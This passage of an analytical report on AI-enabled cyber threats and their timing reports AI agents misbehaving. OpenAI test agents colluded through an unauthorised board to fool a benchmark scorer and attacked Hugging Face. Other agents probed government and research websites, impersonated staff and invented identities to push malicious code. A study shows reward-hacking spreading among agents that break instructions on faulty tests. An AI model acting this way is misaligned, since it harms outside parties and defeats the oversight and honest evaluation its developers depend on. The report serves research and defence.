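Smallest rise likely to be detected ≈ 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of people reporting an incident in the first poll, and n is the number of respondents in each poll. The factor of 2.8 gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

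A later Epoch AI and Ipsos survey, *Polling on AI usage* (2026), had 2,015 respondents. If the two cyber polls were about that size and 10% of adults reported an incident in June, the polls would probably have detected a rise of 2.6 percentage points. They would usually have missed a rise of one point, which would mean more than 2.5 million additional victims. If an incident affected only 1% of people, its rate would have had to roughly double for the polls to be likely to detect the change.

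The real threshold is probably higher, because pollsters weight their samples to match the population, which reduces precision. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) surveyed 4,682 adults with a margin of error of 1.91 points, about the same as a perfectly random sample of 2,600. A similar loss of precision would raise the threshold from 2.6 points to 3.5.

The Consumer Reports survey found that 17% of adults had ever lost money to a scam, including those who later got it back. Because this is a lifetime figure, it would barely change in a few months even if scams became much more common. Americans reported $20.88 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, up 26% from 2024, according to Swif's *150+ Cyber Security Statistics and Insights for 2026* (2026). Since losses were already rising this quickly, another 26% increase in 2026 would be weak evidence that agents had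 increased losses.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Cyber incidents nearly tripled in six months as AI tools spread* (2026) gives a much sharper increase, from 3,500 to almost 10,000 incidents a year, repeating a social media post that credits the estimate to "Rand Group". The post doesn't define an incident, and better reporting could produce the same rise. The estimate is still compatible with the polls, because 10,000 incidents a year could easily go unnoticed in a country with more than 250 million adults.

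Polls of individuals also miss attacks on organisations and intrusions that nobody has noticed. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model in training gained access to non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days later, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*. The portal held no individual medical records, so no patient could have reported the incident to a pollster.

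### Criminals and spies

The clearest signs of growing criminal use came in October. According to the Center for AI Safety, Reuters reported that one criminal had used agents to hack more than 100 companies, and Microsoft said another hacker was using an AI tool called ARTEX against hundreds of organisations.

These attacks grow with the number of agents, but they need only a small share of the chip supply, since four rented B300s can run a hundred agents on a small model. Researchers at the security company Claroty developed working exploits against supermarket refrigeration systems in 28 minutes, spending about $6 on AI. At that price, even a tenfold rise in the cost of computing wouldn't put off many criminals.

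The damage in October is harder to judge than the activity. Many operators took their websites offline while they fixed the PHP flaws, which was harmful in itself. But the New South Wales government said none of its agencies had reported a breach, according to ASPI's *An AI-found flaw knocks Australian sites offline* (2026). In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) took reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, although he expected large numbers of new flaws to keep turning up for a long time.

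The best-known espionage case is a year older. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations that September. According to a Guardian report that a reader quoted under Schneier's *Friday Squid Blogging* (2025), the group broke into a handful of these organisations. Anthropic believed it was the first documented large-scale attack carried out mostly without human intervention. Claude made many mistakes, such as inventing facts about its targets and presenting freely available information as discoveries.

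Claude's weights are not public, so it ran on hardware that Anthropic controlled. A shortage of chips would probably not have stopped the campaign. At Li and Bye's figure of $50 an hour for each agent using a leading model, running 30 agents nonstop for a week costs about $250,000, which a state can afford. Anthropic was much better placed to stop the campaign, because it could close the accounts.

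Dangerous attackers may also be getting harder to recognise. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) questions the traditional assumption that investigators can judge how dangerous a hacker is by their technical sophistication or range of techniques. An agent can provide both to someone who lacks them.

### Agents that attacked outsiders by accident

Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved no criminals. The best documented is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to exchange messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and had exchanged more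 than 70,000.

The agents were looking for a way to fool the program that scored the benchmark. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task but gave the others information. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and about 700 agents took part. They seem to have wanted mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The evidence is unusually good. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, and Redwood Research says the company shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI's own investigation was far larger, covering more than 7 billion agent runs and using over 3 million GPU-hours, according to Ben Arent's notes on a talk by two OpenAI employees. At October's H100 rental prices, that computing would cost about $8 million, so a chip shortage can also hold back the people who investigate such attacks.

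The agents ran on computing capacity that OpenAI owned or rented. Even if each of the 1,200 agents had needed an entire H100, they would have used less than 0.1% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. The number of agents still mattered, because together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. A laboratory with only enough chips to run one test at a time might have avoided the attack, but every leading laboratory has far more than that.

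Other accidents began with ordinary work. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examines tens of thousands of requests that agents had apparently sent through a web security service to get around access restrictions. The agents were mostly looking for public data. When ordinary methods failed, they tried to hack three data providers, including an Australian government website. They sent only a few probes to each, and none appears to have succeeded. The researchers linked two of the three attempts to OpenAI agents.

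A follow-up, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), found two more failed hacking attempts and aggressive probing of many American government sites. The researchers found no case in those datasets where agents had obtained non-public information.

A company that runs ten times as many agents should have ten times as many accidents like these, unless it also makes them less likely. The accident rate varies greatly with the model and the safeguards. In July, AISI ran a cybersecurity test 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real targets outside the test. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that Claude Mythos 5 carried out 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol the other two. One agent invented several online identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code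 into an open-source project, but a human reviewer rejected the code.

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the safeguards against hacking, so 8% is far higher than the rate expected in normal use. It ran the tests in its own research environment, but the models are closed, so most of the computing presumably happened on hardware controlled by their developers. A test of 122 runs needs so little computing that it could go ahead in almost any GPU shortage. Better training seems more likely than a shortage to reduce such behavior. Anthropic said its newer models were less likely to act this way, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

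Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three similar events in October, which involved a company called Trajectory Labs and took place during a third-party alignment evaluation. Agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, but they accessed no private data. Evaluations run on computing provided for the purpose, and a few agents are enough to probe one website, so scarcer chips might have delayed this evaluation but would not have made it safer.

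### When agents learn to cheat from one another

The Hugging Face attack raises the possibility that agents behave worse together than alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this with programming problems that included one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any impossible task. Cheating meant writing code to produce the wrong answer that the faulty test required.

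Vaid found that only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each teammate's submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted them. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. The table shows the share of agents that cheated:

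| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so agents don't inevitably copy the cheating they see.

Catching the cheats only partly helped, since other agents could still learn a working method from a cheat labelled "rejected". An AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats still copied the idea.

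Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2% of the time. If those rates held, 256 agents with cheating neighbours would produce about 113 cheats, and 256 without them about 5. Both groups would use the same amount of hardware.

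Large groups alone didn't cause cheating. With an empty record, only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated. The networks' results also varied widely between tasks. On one of the two problems Vaid used, cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but on the other every agent followed the rule. The total of 20,111 agents counts an agent again in each round, so there were at most about 12,400 separate agents.

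The experiments are good evidence that testing agents one at a time can miss bad behaviour, but weaker evidence of how often it arises in practice, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem. A simple warning from an honest agent also greatly reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings worked much less well once a cheat had passed the check, so Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

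### Computer worms

The worst cyberattacks are rare, so counts of recent incidents reveal little about them. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates the damage from two 2017 worms that spread from computer to computer and destroyed or encrypted data. WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. Both could have been much worse. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion.

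Both worms used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked. The attackers turned the leaked exploits into worms in less than two months, which suggests that writing the exploits is the hard part. Halstead and Righetti call them "elite exploits", which spread without anyone clicking on anything, give the attacker extensive control of a machine, and work against widely used software.

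The study's risk model combines attackers' ability to develop such a worm, their willingness to release it and the damage it would do. Halstead and Righetti compared a world without further AI progress with one where AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit in three months. By default, they assumed the AI model had no safeguards and anyone could download it. The expected damage from the first major worm was $1–10 billion a year higher in the second world. In a survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters, the median estimate of total worm damage, including any later worms, rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

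These figures are very uncertain. Each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, who disagreed widely about how capable mid-level hackers are and how willing states would be to release a worm. Their total is also far above the historical record. WannaCry and NotPetya cost about $1.2 billion a year when averaged over 2017 to 2025. But the survey took place before Mythos Preview greatly improved on earlier models at writing exploits, so respondents may have underestimated how soon AI could provide this help.

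More chips would add little to this risk. Worms like WannaCry are ordinary programs that run on the victims' own processors, so they need no GPUs to spread. An attacker would need AI only to develop the exploit. Running an agent on a leading model for 500 hours, about three months of full-time work, would cost around $25,000. The risk depends on how many people can get a model with the necessary skill and no effective safeguards.

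The absence of a major AI-built worm so far is only mildly reassuring. Suppose AI has tripled the yearly chance of a worm that causes $10 billion in damage, from 5% to 15%. A year without one would still be 85% likely, compared with 95% if AI had made no difference.

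## What do these trends suggest about when threats will arrive?

If a leading closed model first offers a dangerous ability in January 2027, an open-weight model will probably have it by July or August. A criminal group that can afford to rent a server could then run the open-weight model without depending on the developer. Someone on a small budget who wants to run 100 to 1,000 agents with this ability would have to wait roughly two to six years longer. The number of chips in the world has little effect on these dates. The largest uncertainty is when the leading model gets the ability, because AI development seems to have sped up in 2026.

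### A simple way to estimate the date

For threats that depend on private access to many capable agents, a rough date comes from adding two delays to a starting point:

Date = date a leading model has the ability + lag until an open-weight model has it + time until enough copies are affordable

The time until enough copies are affordable depends on the budget:

Years until affordable = ln(monthly cost at the start / monthly budget) / ln(yearly price factor)

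The price factor is 13 if prices fall 13-fold a year. If the budget covers the cost from the start, there is no wait.

The estimate of July or August 2027 is based on how far open-weight models have recently been behind the best closed ones in hacking, which is six to seven months. Suppose 58 agents using the new open model share a server that rents for $58 an hour, so each agent costs $1 an hour, or $720 a month. A group with $72,000 a month could run 100 agents immediately, while a person with $720 a month could run one. The table shows when $720 a month would pay for more agents, counting from 1 August 2027.

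| Yearly fall in price | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | May 2029 | April 2030 |
| 10-fold | August 2029 | August 2030 |
| 5-fold | June 2030 | November 2031 |
| 3-fold | October 2031 | November 2033 |

Roodman's average for benchmark questions was 13-fold. The 10-fold and 5-fold rows are the ends of the range found by Gundlach and colleagues, who estimate that better algorithms alone contribute about 3-fold. For people who run an open model themselves, and so gain only from better algorithms and cheaper chips, a factor between 3 and 4.5 (3 × 1.49) is probably most realistic. At that rate, the 1,000-agent mark would come in 2032 or 2033.

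Prices also fall more slowly as an ability gets older. If the pace slows evenly from Roodman's 75-fold a year to 4.7-fold two years later, a 1,000-fold fall takes 2.7 years from the day the ability appears. If an open release follows six and a half months after that day, a 1,000-fold fall from the price at release takes 3.5 years, because the fastest decline has already happened.

These waits matter only for attacks that need large numbers of agents. Finding one good exploit may take only a handful, in which case the threat arrives when the open model is released.

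### Which trend matters most

If a fixed budget buys 13 times as many agents of a given ability each year, it buys 1,000 times as many after about 2.7 years. A chip stock that grows 2.5-fold a year takes about 7.5 years to grow 1,000-fold. Agent capacity would take 4.5 years even if it grew 4.6-fold a year again, which is unlikely.

For the whole world, the number of agents grows about 22-fold a year, which is the 13-fold fall in price multiplied by 1.7-fold growth in spending. For one person whose budget stays the same, it grows 13-fold. Multiplying 13 by the full 2.5-fold growth would give 32-fold, but this would count better chips twice. The 2.5-fold growth consists of 70% more spending and 49% more performance per dollar, and the 13-fold fall in price already includes that 49%.

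If chips stopped improving but everything else continued, the yearly factor would drop from 13 to 8.7, and the 1,000-fold fall would take 3.2 years instead of 2.7. If only chips improved, it would take 17 years.

Higher GPU prices don't delay threats by much either. H100 rental prices rose about 50% between January and August 2026. If the number of agents an attacker can afford grows 13-fold a year, an increase of that size delays reaching any given number by two months, or by three months if growth is 5-fold. An attacker with ten times as much money as another can afford the same number of agents 11 months earlier at the faster rate, or 17 months earlier at the slower one.

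Each month added to the open-weight lag would delay everything that follows it by a month. The think tank IFP estimated that American developers lead Chinese ones by about 6.5 months, and that their larger computing budgets would give them a lead of about 13 months if Chinese companies didn't train on the output of American models (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). If that is right, stopping this training could delay open-weight threats by about half a year, longer than a doubling of GPU rents would.

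### Threats that don't wait for open models

Attackers with access to a closed model can use it as soon as it comes out. The Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic detected in 2025 used Claude Code, so it didn't have to wait for open-weight models to catch up.

Accidents can happen earlier still, because developers use their models before releasing them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models in November 2026, the oldest of which had finished training in July. For an ability that reaches customers in January 2027, the dates might look like this:

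| Who can use the ability | Likely from |
|---|---|
| The developer's staff and test agents | Autumn 2026 |
| Customers of the closed model, including any criminals it fails to detect | January 2027 |
| Anyone who can rent a large server | July or August 2027 |
| Someone with one gaming card | January 2028, or later for long tasks |

The last row assumes that small models lag the best ones by a year. This lag would also delay an agent that has to copy its own weights from machine to machine, unless it could find large unguarded servers.

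### Faster progress at Anthropic

All of these dates would be earlier if leading models improve faster than they used to. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave the non-profit METR 11 weeks of access to internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and about 15 interviews with staff. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. At twice the old pace, an ability that seemed a year away would arrive in six months. At 1.3 times the old pace it would take about nine months, and at three times it would take four.

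The main public evidence is a set of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. For dating a threat, 1.4 is arguably the better number, because the date depends on when any company first reaches the ability. At that rate, progress that used to take a year would take less than nine months.

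METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up, and attributed most of it to AI that helps with research. Employees who used the strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, six times the estimated increase in the pace of progress. Either they overestimated the benefit or something else, such as waiting for experiments to finish, still holds research back. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

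Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said many of the conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

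### Faster pretraining at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. It puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91 on the company's own code. A model at about 0.76 began to solve important open problems in mathematics. The post predicts further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't specify them.

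Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out one internal model. The measure fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to between 0.70 and 0.68 would take five or six months at the new rate, compared with about three years at the old one.

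The new rate may not last, though. OpenAI credits it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, instead attributes it to OpenAI catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. By this account, a model from around March 2026 combined two years of research, and OpenAI then had spare computing to train larger ones, so part of the jump would happen only once. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was also 0.08, so a large fall between successive models isn't new.

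Even a lasting improvement would be an uncertain guide to agents' capabilities. As Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to write code and solve problems. An agent can become much more capable without any change in this measure, so relying on it could mean missing a new threat as easily as exaggerating one.

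### Reasons for later dates

The memory shortage should last through 2027, and the next generation of Nvidia chips brings a much smaller gain than the last one did. Both make agents more expensive than they would otherwise be, but price increases of the size seen so far delay people with small budgets by only a few months.

A shortage of money could have a larger effect. Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now all spend more on capital investment than their operations bring in, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. Google had not done this before in its 22 years as a public company. Together with Microsoft, they invested $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, and analysts expect well over $1 trillion in 2027. AI revenue has grown faster than investment, so a collapse doesn't look imminent. But Epoch AI argues that leading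 laboratories can't keep expanding at their recent pace unless the whole industry builds even faster. If lenders cut back, the laboratories would be slower to train stronger models, and every later date would slip too.

The laboratories are taking a growing share of the GPU supply. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, while total spending on AI chips has been growing only 1.7-fold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This leaves less for everyone else and raises GPU rental prices. But the computing also helps the laboratories reach new abilities sooner, so on balance it could well make threats arrive earlier.

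Agents may also be less capable in practice than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares data on real work at OpenAI and Google with forecasts. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's measurements would predict. Naam's explanation is that real work is messier than benchmark tasks, which tend to be ones that a program can mark as right or wrong.

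Breaking into an unfamiliar network is messy too, so Naam's argument probably applies to attacks. But even when agents improve slowly at single tasks, their chance of completing a series of tasks can rise quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's agents succeeded at 23% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours in March, and 46% in October. If an operation consists of three such tasks and failures are independent, the chance of completing it rose from about 1% to 10%.

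### How the AI 2027 compute forecast has done

In the *Compute Forecast* he wrote for AI 2027 in April 2025, Romeo Dean expected the world's stock of AI computing to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027. The table compares his forecast with Epoch AI's estimates. The mid-2026 forecast is interpolated, and the outcomes for the end of 2026 assume that recent growth continued.

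| Date | Forecast | Sold | Probably running |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million | 12–16 million |
| Mid-2026 | 27 million | 33 million | 20–26 million |
| End of 2026 | 40 million | over 50 million | 33–42 million |

Dean forecast the computing that would be available, which is closer to chips running than to chips sold. Measured against running chips, the forecast was somewhat high for 2025 and is now about right. If the number of running chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will reach 80 to 105 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, so 100 million is still plausible.

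Dean's forecast of the leading company's computing power was also close. It assumed the company would have about 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and grow 3.4-fold a year, which gives 1.6 million a year later. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is 1.74 million. Dean's forecasts for spending and power were less accurate. Dean expected data-centre spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027, but the industry was already approaching that annual rate in 2026. The forecast for power at the end of 2025 was 15 gigawatts, about half of the AI Index's figure, although the two may not cover exactly the same facilities.

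This good record lends little support to the dates in AI 2027's story of superhuman AI researchers. Dean describes the supply forecast as largely independent of that story, and the later parts, such as the million fast copies, as far more dependent on it. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR's findings put Anthropic several months ahead of the story's schedule, while Naam thinks agents are falling behind it. Both could be right, because METR measured well-specified tasks and Naam looked at everyday work.

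### Other dated forecasts

Few forecasters have put both a date and a probability on serious misuse of agents or on loss of control. The closest to a formal forecast is a small survey in which METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 8 AI forecasting specialists and 10 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, about a threefold acceleration in AI progress before 2029. This meant AI advancing as much in two years as it had between the start of 2018 and the start of 2024. The survey measured progress in "effective compute", which combines more computing power with better algorithms.

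The specialists gave this a median chance of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. When asked to assume AI could outperform people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, while the specialists hardly changed theirs. The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, the specialists' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. With so few participants and such large disagreements, the medians could easily have been different.

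The threefold threshold is at the top of the range that METR now considers possible for Anthropic. One company's benchmark scores aren't the same as the whole field's effective compute, but 8% looks too low today. According to thezvi, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt also expected slower progress, predicting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

Some informal forecasts about self-spreading agents can also now be checked. *Personality Self-Replicators* gave a chance below 20% of serious harm in 2026. With less than a month of the year left, there is no clear case of such harm, which was the more likely outcome under that estimate. One commenter expected open models to take six to nine months from March to match Claude Opus 4.6. That was too cautious, at least on command-line tasks, since testers already had GLM-5.2 by July.

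More ambitious predictions cover the next two years. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude could be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027 and close to fully automating it by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028. Either development would mean that leading models gain dangerous abilities sooner, though neither is itself a forecast of harm.

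*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that fully autonomous cyberweapons will almost certainly arrive long before superintelligence, but gives no date. Dubber and Lazar go through the seven standard stages of a cyberattack, from reconnaissance to the final damage, and find that AI tools could already handle all but the last largely by themselves. The remaining work was mostly to combine the tools and make the planning reliable. They also expect states to deploy such weapons before testing them fully, partly because a weapon that retaliates automatically would deter a first strike. Agents carried out most of an espionage campaign within months of the paper, which supports their general point. But there was no public evidence of a fully autonomous military weapon when they wrote, and their argument doesn't show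 how soon a state would trust one.

### Can defenders keep ahead?

Defenders may have time to prepare for these threats because they hold most of the world's computing power and can use new models first. If attackers have to wait for an open model, defenders get six or seven months to find and fix the flaws attackers would find with it. The surge of disclosures after Claude Mythos Preview suggests some defenders use this time well.

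How much a head start helps depends on how quickly people install fixes. Suppose defenders find a flaw and publish a fix on the first day, and half of the systems still vulnerable install it each month. After six and a half months, about 1% are still vulnerable. The share still vulnerable at that point would be 22% if it took three months for each half to install the fix, and 69% if it took a year.

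Even a 1% share of unpatched machines can be enough for an attacker who needs only one way in. If a company has 200 exposed machines, each with an independent 1.1% chance of being unpatched, there is an 89% chance that at least one is unpatched. In practice, a single team usually manages all the machines, so they tend to be either all patched or all neglected, which is better for well-run companies and much worse for the others.

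Publishing a fix also helps attackers find the flaw, because they can compare the old code with the new. The millions of attacks on the PHP flaws in October came after the maintainers had announced the flaws. The WannaCry worm spread in 2017, about two months after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it used, and many organisations still hadn't installed the fix.

Most attackers need more than one success. After the first break-in, they usually have to find valuable data, gain more access and avoid notice, and the defender needs to detect only one of these steps. If an intrusion takes ten steps and each has a 10% chance of raising an alarm, there is a 65% chance of at least one alarm. Alarms give less protection against fast-moving agents when nobody reads them for days.

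Owning most of the chips helps defenders only if the owners use them to defend the right systems. At $1 an hour each, 100 agents searching for flaws day and night cost $72,000 a month. A bank can easily afford that, but a small hospital can't, so it depends on its software suppliers to find the flaws and on its own staff to install the fixes. The head start therefore protects cloud companies and major software firms far better than it protects hospitals, local governments or the owners of old devices that no longer get updates.

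For services that can't be patched quickly, Dubber and Lazar recommend backups that don't depend on computers. In one of their hypothetical attacks, an agent learns that an electoral commission prints its voter rolls a week before the election, so it wipes the servers the day before printing. A commission that printed the rolls a month earlier would still have a usable copy.
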